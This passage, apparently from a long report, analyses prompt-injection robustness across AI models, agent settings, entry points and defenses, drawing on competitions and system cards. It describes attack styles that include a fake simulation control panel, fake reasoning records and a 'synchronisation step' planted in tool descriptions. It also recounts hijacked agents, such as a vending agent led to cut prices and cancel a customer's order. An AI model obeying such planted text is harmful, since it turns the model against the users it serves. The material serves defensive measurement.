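Several features of the design support attributing this spread to the models. Within each scenario, the models started from the same conversation and had the same tools, and Gray Swan asked vendors to switch off any filters outside the model. Participants saw random code names, so they didn't know which model they were attacking. That matters because Anthropic, whose model did best, had proposed the competition and advised on its design. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and the models' ranking stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with their reasoning modes on, while the other models ran with theirs off.

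General ability explains little of the difference in attack success rates between models. Dziemian and colleagues compared these rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a weak negative correlation (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). If ability and resistance were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still occur about three times in ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on the science test, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 4.8% of the time, a little over half Gemini's rate. Within the Claude family, the more capable models resisted better, with attacks succeeding 1.3% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw ability.

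### Attacks that beat a strong model usually beat weaker ones

A ranking could reflect which attacks people happened to try on each model. To test how well attacks transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each pairing of model and scenario, and ran them on all 13 models and two others. Success rates were much higher than in the competition because every attack had already worked on at least one model. The rates ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

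The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. The attacks collected from Qwen3 VL succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, but only 1% of them worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none worked on Opus.

The weaknesses of the strong models look roughly like a subset of those of the weak ones, so a single scale of resistance describes much of the data. If the models had unrelated weaknesses, attacks would carry over poorly in both directions. The transfer results are better evidence for a property of the model than the competition rates are, because here every model faces nearly the same attacks.

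The evidence for this pattern is limited. Forty-four attacks is a small set, and participants could adapt a text that had worked on one model for use on another, which would exaggerate how well attacks carry over. Attacks also did not always work when repeated on the model they had originally beaten. The models' ranking changed slightly too. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the weakest model in the competition, did somewhat better than Qwen3 VL on the collected attacks, at 45%.

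*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* found a similar barrier with attacks written by software. Attacks tuned on small open models with about four billion parameters did not carry over to GPT-5. The researchers did better when they queried GPT-5 directly and had a language model keep rewriting the attack based on its responses. These attacks succeeded against GPT-5 on 30% of their AgentDojo task pairs within four independent attempts.

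Some attacks worked across many scenarios and models with almost no changes. In one template, participants told the model that it was inside a simulation and gave it a fake control panel for changing its rules. They submitted 63 near-identical versions, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suspect a weakness in the way developers teach models to follow instructions. Such a weakness would be a property of the models, but it wouldn't distinguish them much from each other.

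### The same models in three settings

The competition also produced evidence that an agent's tools matter. Averaged over the models, attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time against agents with specialized tools, 3.13% against computer-use agents and 2.51% against coding agents. With this many attempts, the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

A factor of two between settings looks small beside a factor of 17 between models, but the comparison is unfair to the settings. Averaging over 13 models hides cases in which a setting affects one model more than another. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 16.2% in computer use and 8.9% with specialized tools. Claude Opus 4.5 also did worse in computer use, at 1.1% against 0.6%. Dziemian and colleagues' text names Opus as the only model for which specialized tools were not the weakest setting, but their own figures make Gemini a second exception. (Anthropic's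 own tests also give different results for different types of agent.)

These differences do not isolate the effect of the tools, because the three settings also differ in their tasks, the harmful actions and where the attacker's text appears. Three of the models were not tested on computer use because they cannot process images. The settings also differ in realism. Gray Swan took the coding conversations from real coding sessions, while many of the tool outputs in the other scenarios were generated by a language model or prepared in advance.

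Dziemian and colleagues suggest that this last difference may explain the low coding rate, because real coding sessions may look more like the material developers use to train their models to resist attacks. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, even the resistance that comes from the model's weights depends on how closely a deployment resembles the developer's training environments.

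### How developers train for resistance

Training a model to resist prompt injection is harder than training it to refuse harmful requests. A model can stop once it has refused a request, but with an injection it has to ignore the attacker's text and still use the rest of the email or file to finish the user's task.

Developers usually start by building simulated tasks and planting attacks in the tool outputs. They can then adjust the model in several ways. In supervised training, they record what the model does when the data is clean and train it to take the same steps when the attack is present. In preference training, they give the model a good response and a hijacked one and make the good one more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model works through the attacked task itself and receives a reward at the end. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, write a common form of this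 reward as

reward = U × (1 − A),

where U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. The model earns the reward only by doing the first without the second. The formula gives no credit for ignoring the attack and then failing the task, so a model can't earn anything by refusing everything.

Training a model specifically to resist prompt injection doesn't guarantee that it will be among the most robust. Meta trained the open-weight model SecAlign-70B for this purpose, but Dziemian and colleagues place it in a group of open-weight models that were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT families in the Gray Swan competition.

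The quality of the training attacks matters a great deal, but people write them slowly. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to produce them instead. OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red was rewarded for causing a valid failure, and the defenders were rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. Depending on the scenario, GPT-Red could control part of a file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. As the defenders improved, it had to find new attacks. OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, and it had used weaker predecessors in training each production model since GPT-5.3.

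An early version found an attack that places a fake record of the model's own reasoning in a user's message. The attack's success rate reached 95% or more against GPT-5.1 but was below 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Fake reasoning was also the most successful of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified in the Gray Swan attempts, so the training addressed a weakness that human attackers had also exploited.

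### OpenAI's robustness scores

OpenAI publishes its results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores on two older tests that plant attacks in tool outputs. One covers connectors, which link the model to outside services, and the other covers search and function calling, using stronger attacks in largely the same format. Newer cards report resistance to indirect attacks by GPT-Red. In the table, higher scores are better, and a dash means there is no figure to compare.

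| Model | Connectors | Search and function calling | Indirect attacks by GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 64.9% | 42.3% | – |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.1% | 56.8% | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 99.8% | 69.7% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 91.0% | 96.23% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100.0% | 94.6% | 96.68% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.9% | 89.7% | 97.06% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 99.79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | – | – | 97.13% |
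| GPT-6 Luna | – | – | 95.80% |

The GPT-Red scores for the GPT-5.6 models are based on the failure rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The Astra score comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI published its results for GPT-6 Sol and Luna on October 7 in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), and the two scores come from a Chinese news report on that document, 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. These are no longer OpenAI's newest models, since OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17.

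The gains on the older tests are large, and they come from changes to the model while the type of test stays the same. This supports the view that training can make a model much more resistant. However, GPT-5.4 scored 99.8% on the connector test and only 69.7% on the other. A buyer who saw only the connector score would have thought the problem nearly solved. OpenAI dropped both tests with GPT-6 Astra because recent models had scored too close to the maximum.

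Of the three GPT-5.6 models, Luna ranked last on the search and function-calling tests but first against GPT-Red. The gaps are small, and it is unclear from OpenAI's figures whether they exceed the noise. Still, closely related models can rank differently on different tests, even when one company runs all the tests.

Attacks typed directly into the chat were far less successful. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, and GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% on OpenAI's test of whether a model follows the developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. For an agent that reads outside content, the relevant figure is the 97.13%, a failure rate of 2.87%.

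OpenAI calculates that failure rate by dividing GPT-Red's successes by the number of times it queried the defending model. GPT-Red improves its attacks by trial and error. If it broke every scenario on its 35th query and then stopped, the failure rate would also be about 2.9%. An agent that scores 97% could therefore be one that a persistent attacker can break in nearly every scenario, or one that is secure except for a few weak spots.

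OpenAI also uses the same attacker, GPT-Red, to both train and test the model. It reports testing in environments held out from training, which guards against memorization of the scenarios but doesn't rule out that the model has learned GPT-Red's usual methods. For jailbreaks, OpenAI took half the test prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data, which is a better check. For injection, it supplements its internal score with outside tests by Gray Swan.

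### More training attacks, but a weaker defense

If a model can overfit to one attacker, training it on more of that attacker's injections may not help. In a study by He and colleagues, two published tools that use reinforcement learning to write injections, PISmith and RL-Hammer, each attacked two small open models across 560 simulated tasks. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

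The researchers then trained copies of the models on each collection, either with reinforcement learning or to imitate the model's behavior on clean data. They tested these copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks, with three attack methods that were absent from training. Two of the methods revised the attack over around 250 attempts per task. The table shows how many tasks the most successful method hijacked.

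| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

In three of the four comparisons, the larger collection produced the agent that was easier to hijack. Only the first gap is bigger than two tasks, so most of the evidence for this pattern comes from one comparison. The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend. Zorz (2026) notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the team chose them because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The experiment also compares the output of two different tools, so it does not show that adding attacks to a given collection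 makes an agent easier to hijack.

He and colleagues attribute this to both tools repeating themselves. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as announcing that the user's task is already complete, it can collect more rewards by rewording the trick for new tasks. The tools have checks meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in the text, and RL-Hammer's developers had found that it could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words.

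To test the explanation, the team had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, then condensed the descriptions into a few recurring strategies. They scored how well these strategies accounted for attacks from an unrelated source, on a scale from 0 to 1. For RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, the score leveled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the early rounds. The team's own system, PIPETTE, reached about 0.60. It gives its attacking model extra reward for successful attacks that the known strategies don't explain. The result supports the explanation that variety was missing, although language models produced both the descriptions and the grades.

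PIPETTE also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Attackers who kept revising their text succeeded against the resulting agents on at most 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. Because PIPETTE changes both the attacks and the training method, this result can't be attributed to the variety of attacks alone.

The study also measured how the standard methods affected performance on ordinary tasks. Training by imitation gave the lower hijacking rates in the table, but it cut the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the Llama model completed from 40% to about 16%. Part of that model's apparent resistance may therefore have been an inability to complete tasks. Zorz reports that Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks after training with PIPETTE, slightly more than the 61.86% it completed before.

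### From a ranking to a level of risk

The Gray Swan ranking is useful to a deployer who has already chosen the tools and now needs a model. If attempts were independent and every scenario equally difficult, an attacker would need about eight attempts for an even chance of success against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 138 against Claude Opus 4.5. The transfer experiment suggests that this difference in effort would largely persist with different attack texts. It might not persist after every change to the deployment, since in some other tests the order of the models depends on where the planted text arrives.

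The success rates apply to other settings much less well than the ranking of the models does. The scenarios varied in difficulty, and all the successful attacks on Opus came from 13 of the 37. If participants spread their attempts evenly, the rate within those 13 was about 1.4%, nearly three times the published figure. A company's risk therefore depends on whether its agent resembles one of the 13. Participants also chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a small number of skilled people contributed a large share of the successes, so a different group would have produced different rates.

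Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could read the whole conversation before writing the attack and knew the exact action to aim for, advantages that real attackers often lack. But the rates are an upper bound only for attackers with the participants' skill and patience. OpenAI recreated the competition's scenarios and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in them. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers, though it had been trained on other scenarios. OpenAI does not state how many attempts each side made, so persistence may explain part of the gap.

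An attacker can also succeed without full knowledge of the model and harness. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to attack an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red lacked that full knowledge, but it had a description of the system and a simulated copy to practice on. It then made the live agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

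## How different are one model's results in coding, browsing and computer use?

Anthropic's system cards list separate attack success rates for agents that write code, browse the web, or operate a computer through its graphical interface. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about twice as often in computer use as with specialized tools, but some gaps in the system cards are much larger. The best-known example is in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6.

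Anthropic tested the model in coding and computer use with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error. It tested browsing with its own attacker. Shade made 200 attempts in each scenario, and the browser attacker made ten. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the success rate of a single attempt, and the second is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The safeguards are mainly classifiers that look for injections and alert the model to them.

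| Opus 4.6 as | Reasoning mode | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | On | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Coding agent | Off | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Computer-use agent | On | 17.8% / 78.6% | 9.7% / 57.1% |
| Computer-use agent | Off | 20.0% / 85.7% | 10.0% / 64.3% |
| Browser agent | On | 0.29% / 2.06% | – |
| Browser agent | Off | 0.49% / 2.83% | 0.08% / 0.77% |

### What 200 attempts add up to

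Suppose that every attempt has the same probability *p* of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is then

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, and the chance of failing 200 times in a row would be about one in 100 quadrillion. Yet after 200 attempts, Shade had succeeded in only 78.6% of the scenarios, probably because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. Shade's attempts aren't fully independent, since each can build on the last, but that alone would explain the result only if 200 attempts were equivalent to just eight independent ones.

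Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports 14 computer-use scenarios. Every 200-attempt figure in February's computer-use results is a multiple of 1/14, so 78.6% probably means that Shade succeeded at least once in 11 scenarios and failed all 200 attempts in each of the other three. Those three may still be vulnerable, because 200 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.5% per attempt.

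The safeguards look better against one attempt than against 200 for the same reason. They cut the success rate of a single attempt almost in half, from 17.8% to 9.7%, but the number of scenarios broken within 200 attempts fell only from 11 to eight. If half of all attempts succeed in a scenario, cutting that to a quarter barely delays an attacker who can try 200 times.

As with OpenAI's scores, an average rate can hide a few weak spots. In the July tests, Shade succeeded in 0.54% of its attempts on Opus 5 in computer use and 0.56% in coding. All the computer-use successes came from one of 14 scenarios, where about 7.5% of attempts worked, while the coding successes came from 13 of 40 scenarios. If every scenario had been equally difficult, the formula predicts that about two-thirds of the scenarios in each setting would have had at least one successful attack.

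### Did only the available actions change?

The February figures spread widely, along with an explanation of why they differed. WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells login and access-control software, argues that prompt injection depends on "the surface, not the model" and says of the two results, "Only the available actions changed." VentureBeat described moving "that same attack" from coding to a graphical interface. If this were right, Anthropic would have run something close to a controlled experiment in which only the agent's tools changed.

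The figures are correct, but the computer-use test used a stronger attack than the coding test. Opus 4.5 with reasoning on had already reached a 0% attack success rate in the older computer-use test, so Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger version of Shade in that setting. Against Opus 4.6 in computer use, the older version succeeded in 0% of scenarios with reasoning on, the same as in coding, and in 7.14% with reasoning off. The stronger version raised the success rate from 0% to 78.6% with the same model in the same type of agent, an increase as large as the whole gap that WorkOS attributes to the available actions.

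A stronger attacker had a similar effect in coding. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that Gray Swan trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Claude Sonnet 5, this raised the share of attempts that succeeded from 0.3% to 19.5%, and the number of coding scenarios broken from seven to 36 out of 40. Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically well prepared, because Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios it attacked. Even so, the result suggests that a success rate near 0% in coding can reflect a weak attacker as much as a safe setting. The February card includes no comparable test of Opus 4.6, whose 0% rate might have been higher against a stronger attacker.

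The browser results for Opus 4.6 changed just as much. In February, attacks succeeded in 2.06% of 389 scenarios when the model had no safeguards. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, the figure for Opus 4.6 in a newer browser test was 80.41%, apparently out of 148 scenarios. Browsing looks like one of the model's safest settings in Anthropic's February test, but its most dangerous in the one reported in April.

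Several other things differed between the settings in February:

| | Coding | Computer use | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Shade | A stronger version of Shade | Anthropic's own |
| Scenarios | Probably 40 | Probably 14 | 389 |
| Attempts per scenario | 200 | 200 | 10 |
| Where the agent meets the attack | Tool responses | A graphical interface | Screenshots or page text |

The tests also differed in how they handled the agent's exposure to injections. In computer use, the agent could always find the planted text, and the scenarios were simpler than real work, so Anthropic expects lower rates in practice. In browsing, the agent might never open the page containing the injection, so Anthropic counted only injections the model had viewed.

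Training could matter too, because a model trained mostly on attacks in text may be less prepared for the same words in a screenshot. The cards don't show how much of this training each model had in each setting. Anthropic says the July browser scenarios never appeared in training but doesn't say the same of the Shade scenarios.

It isn't clear that the coding agent had fewer options. WorkOS calls the coding environment constrained, but Anthropic doesn't list the tools in either test. If the coding agent had a terminal, like the agents in INFUSE, it may have been able to do more damage than an agent that clicks buttons. The gap between 0% and 78.6% therefore doesn't show whether the tools contributed to it, or by how much.

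### Models that change places

Comparing models within one setting is more reliable than comparing settings, because the models face the same scenarios and the same kind of attacker. The July card allows this comparison for four models. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded without added safeguards, with the number of broken scenarios in parentheses. All four models had reasoning turned on.

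| Model | Coding (40 scenarios) | Computer use (14 scenarios) | Browsing (129 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23) | 7.14% (7) | 31.5% (81) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7) | 2.25% (4) | 0.93% (9) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8) | 0.82% (4) | 29.7% (71) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% (13) | 0.54% (1) | 3.70% (11) |

These results come from different tests than the February series. For coding, Gray Swan this time trained Shade against earlier models and then ran it on the newest ones. For browsing, Anthropic replaced its automated attacker with attacks by professional red-teamers and ran the models in Claude Cowork, one of its own products. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 23 coding scenarios, whereas they had succeeded in none against the older Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 may be more vulnerable, or the test may have become harder.

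Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 are the most revealing pair to compare. In coding, attacks succeeded against both at nearly the same rate. In computer use, they succeeded almost three times as often against Sonnet 5, but in browsing they succeeded about 32 times as often against Mythos 5. If the browser test were just harder than the others, both models' rates would have risen without changing which model was more resistant. A single number can't describe these two models because which one is more resistant depends on the setting.

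Turning on reasoning lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in browsing. Only the reasoning mode changed within each comparison, so a developer who turned reasoning on for safety after testing the coding agent would have made the browser agent easier to hijack. Opus 4.6 had shown a smaller reversal in February. Reasoning helped in computer use, but on a Gray Swan benchmark of agents with ordinary tools, an attacker's chance of succeeding within 100 attempts was 14.8% without reasoning and 21.7% with it. Anthropic could not explain the benchmark result because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private.

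The reversals still don't isolate the effect of the tools. Anthropic explains in the Fable 5.1 card that it generated its browser attacks by testing Opus 4.7, then reused them on newer models. If the July attacks also came from testing Opus 4.7, they may work better on models that resemble it. Mythos 5's high rate would then reflect its similarity to Opus 4.7 as well as any general weakness in browsing.

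Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, followed by Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card, although it follows some malicious instructions more readily than earlier models.

### When another model answers

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable, when a classifier detects possible misuse for hacking or biology, an older model, Opus 4.8, can answer instead. With the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic began leaving this mechanism on during its injection tests, as it would be for a customer, so Opus 4.8 could have answered some of the test requests. The table shows the coding results with reasoning on and without the safeguards aimed at prompt injection.

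| Model named in the test | Requests answered by Opus 4.8, older attacker | Successful attempts, older attacker | Successful attempts, stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 0.3% | 19.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57% | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 9.70% | 86.87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 95% | 9.26% | 56.87% |

In July, without this mechanism, the older attacker succeeded in 0.45% of its attempts on Mythos 5. Fable 5 is the same model, but its rate is about 20 times higher because Opus 4.8 answered almost every request. The test seems to have stayed the same, since attacks on Sonnet 5, which never handed a request over, succeeded in seven scenarios both times. A safeguard against a different danger had made the agent more vulnerable to prompt injection, even though its tools and the model named in the results had not changed.

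No attack succeeded in the 369 cases where Fable 5.1 answered a coding request itself. This is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 0.8%, but the cases are not a fair sample, because the classifier decided which requests the model answered. The 9.26% figure is a reasonable estimate for the product a customer would use on similar work, but a poor estimate of Fable 5.1's own resistance.

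The stronger attacker also changed the models' ranking. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but much worse against the stronger one. Safeguards against prompt injection reduced the stronger attacker's success rate on Opus 5 from 90.9% to 18.2%, but with 200 attempts the attacker still succeeded in all 40 scenarios.

### A comparison with similar attacks

A newer Gray Swan benchmark compares settings more fairly than the Shade tests do, because people wrote the attacks for every setting in the same series of competitions. Gray Swan kept 1,804 attacks that worked on several models and ran them in 37 scenarios. An attacker given 15 attempts would succeed against Fable 5.1 in computer use 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0% for agents with ordinary tools.

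Computer use was the weakest setting here, as it was for Opus 4.5 in the original competition. However, Anthropic counted only five successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in about 7,100 runs, so one or two more in coding would have changed this result. Opus 4.8 also answered roughly half of the coding requests, compared with under 10% in the other two settings. The mechanism made no visible difference to the success rate here, unlike in the Shade test. Like the original competition, this benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of the tools.

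### Zero percent in one product

Safeguards can remove large differences between models. In the July browser test, Anthropic also ran its models with auto mode, which combines two checks outside the model. One inspects tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them, and the other blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Auto mode reduced the number of broken scenarios from 71 to zero for Mythos 5 and from 11 to zero for Opus 5.

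The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on the second of these zeros. But Mythos 5 also scored zero with safeguards, even though attacks succeeded in more than half of the scenarios without them, so the result reflects auto mode more than Opus 5. Zero in 129 is also compatible with a true rate of about 2% of scenarios, and if Anthropic was reusing attacks written for Opus 4.7, the attackers may never have tried to get past auto mode. A company that builds its own browser agent on Opus 5 without comparable checks should expect a result closer to the 11 scenarios in which attacks succeeded, and only if its websites, tasks and attackers resemble those in the test.

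## Does it matter where in the toolset the planted instruction arrives?

Coding, computer use and browsing differ in many ways, so Anthropic's results can't isolate the effect of any one difference. A cleaner experiment would keep the model, the user's task, the tools and the attack text the same, and change only where the text arrives. Sakib, Haque and colleagues ran one in May 2026 for *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*.

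### The same text in two places

They tested 13 models from six developers in AgentDojo's four environments and gave each agent a tool that the attacker controls. They added the same attack text, byte for byte, to that tool's description in half of the runs and to its output in the other half. In the text, the attacker warns that the tool produces corrupted output unless the assistant first completes a "synchronisation step", which is whatever the attacker wants done.

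The table gives attack success rates for six of the models, averaged over the four environments.

| Model | Text in a tool output | Text in a tool description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
| Mistral Large | 61.6% | 53.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.9% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.3% | 6.7% |
| All 13 models | 37.5% | 31.5% |

Gemini-3-Flash is the second most resistant of the 13 models when the planted instruction is in a tool's output, but the most vulnerable when it is in a tool's description. GPT-4.1 is the second most vulnerable to instructions in outputs and the third most resistant to those in descriptions.

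Thirteen models make 78 pairs, and in 35 of them (44.9%) the more resistant model changed when the planted text moved between tool outputs and tool descriptions. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs, so the ranking for outputs is almost no help in predicting the ranking for descriptions. Gemini-3-Flash accounts for 11 of the 35 reversals, but without it, 24 of the remaining 66 pairs (36%) reverse. Some reversals involve models with nearly equal rates and may be due to chance, but reversals were common in every environment, from 38.5% of pairs in travel to 57.7% in the office workspace.

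### Neither the model nor the entry point has a score of its own

Moving the planted instruction from tool outputs to tool descriptions raised Gemini-3-Flash's rate by 65.8 points and lowered GPT-4.1's by 48.1, so tool descriptions are not the more dangerous entry point for every model. The average change, a fall of six points, describes neither model. The effect of the entry point depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. We therefore can't say how dangerous tool descriptions are without naming the model, or how resistant GPT-4.1 is without naming the entry point.

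Attack success also depends on what the attacker wants, since some goals are easier to achieve than others. To check that the interaction survives when this is taken into account, Sakib and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 6,830 attempts:

log-odds of success = model + entry point + environment + attacker's goal.

They then added twelve terms that let the effect of the entry point differ from model to model. If the entry point affected all models alike, the usual measure of improvement in fit would be around 12, but it was 1,036. The attempts reuse the same tasks and goals, so they are not fully independent and the exact probability is unreliable, but that is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

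The attacker's goal still mattered more than the entry point. Models differed in which entry point left them more vulnerable, but they differed even more in which goals they carried out.

The experiment also used only one style of attack text, and the wording can also change which model is more vulnerable. In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) put six styles of attack into the data that agents read. The "important template" style succeeded 51.5% of the time against GPT-5 and 23.1% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the "reasoning criteria" style succeeded 45.0% and 63.2% of the time, respectively. In MCPTox, texts borrowed from attacks on tool outputs had almost no effect in tool descriptions. Sakib and colleagues removed parts of their text one at a time, such as the urgency or the justification, and it worked at least as well in descriptions without them. Their attack therefore didn't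 depend on any one of those parts, but this doesn't show how well a differently designed attack would work.

Two features of the design may make the attack more successful in tool descriptions than in outputs. The planted text sets a condition for using the tool, which makes more sense in a description than in the output of a tool that has already run. The description is also in the model's context in every run, whereas the agent sees the poisoned output only if it calls the tool. Moving the text can therefore change both the chance of exposure and the chance of compliance in the risk formula, and the published rates combine the two. Neither feature can explain the result for GPT-4.1, which was more vulnerable to poisoned outputs.

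In a small replication outside AgentDojo, Sakib and colleagues ran four of the models five times in each of four new scenarios. Gemini-3-Flash was again far more vulnerable to instructions in tool descriptions, following every attack there and none in tool outputs. GPT-4.1 was again more vulnerable to attacks in outputs, which succeeded 100% of the time, against 50% in descriptions. For Llama 3.3 70B, the pattern reversed. Attacks on it in AgentDojo had succeeded 32.3% of the time in outputs and 4.8% in descriptions, but in the new scenarios the rates were 25% and 75%. Four scenarios are very few, but the reversal suggests that a model's weaker entry point can depend on the tools and tasks.

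### How much a test of outputs alone misses

In most benchmarks, the attacks arrive in tool outputs. To estimate what such a test misses, Sakib and colleagues took the higher of the two rates for each model in each environment and subtracted the rate for tool outputs. The mean shortfall was 9.1 percentage points, but the median was 1.4.

The mean and median differ because two models, Gemini-3-Flash (65.8 points) and GPT-5.4 (29.4 points), account for about four-fifths of the total shortfall. Without them, the mean falls to 2.1 points. The shortfall was zero for five of the 13 models because outputs were their weaker entry point in every environment. A company that tests only outputs will therefore usually estimate a model's vulnerability about right, but will occasionally underestimate it badly. In this experiment, the largest underestimates would have been for Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4,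 which the company would also have been most likely to choose because only they had rates below 10% on outputs.

One possible reason is that developers have trained recent models mainly against attacks in tool outputs. That is where the attacks appear in both of the older tests OpenAI used to report GPT-5.4's progress, and GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 output attacks in this experiment. Models also need tool descriptions to use the tools correctly, which may make them more likely to follow instructions placed there. No one has tested this explanation, and the difference in exposure may account for part of the gap.

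A model's record in other environments modestly helps a tester predict which entry point will be riskier. For each model, Sakib and colleagues found the riskier entry point in three environments and used it to predict the riskier one in the fourth. The prediction was right in 40 of 52 cases (76.9%), while always predicting outputs would have been right in 34 (65%). An attacker who followed the predictions would have succeeded 44.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% using outputs only and 46.5% if they had always known the riskier entry point. The gain over using outputs only is uncertain because so few models were tested (95% interval −1.5 to 18.2 points).

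The prediction test adds evidence that, for most models, the weaker entry point tends to stay the same across sets of tools. Qwen3-32B is a clear exception. It was more vulnerable to instructions in tool outputs in the Slack and travel environments, but to instructions in tool descriptions in the bank and workspace environments. The prediction failed all four times, so knowing the model and the entry point is not enough to predict Qwen3-32B's vulnerability.

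An attacker who relied on results from other developers' models would have succeeded only 30.5% of the time, less often than one who always used outputs. An attacker who first tried five task pairs through both entry points in the new environment would have succeeded 44.1% of the time, about as often as one who used the predictions. A deployer can run the same test with little effort.

### Defenses that cover one entry point

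A defense can also work at one entry point and fail at another. Sakib and colleagues tested three of AgentDojo's defenses on three models in the banking environment. One repeats the user's request, another puts delimiters around untrusted text, and the third is a filter that withholds tools from the agent. They measured utility as the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Defense | Attack in an output | Attack in a description | Utility |
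|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Delimiters | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 0% | 0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the request looks useful against attacks in tool outputs, where it cuts the success rate by more than 40% and the agent completes more of its tasks, but attacks in tool descriptions still succeed more than half the time. The slight increases in the descriptions column may be noise. The delimiters made almost no difference at either entry point. The tool filter stopped every attack, but the agents completed fewer than half as many tasks as before. The comparison is small and comes from one environment.

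### Entry points that the harness opens or closes

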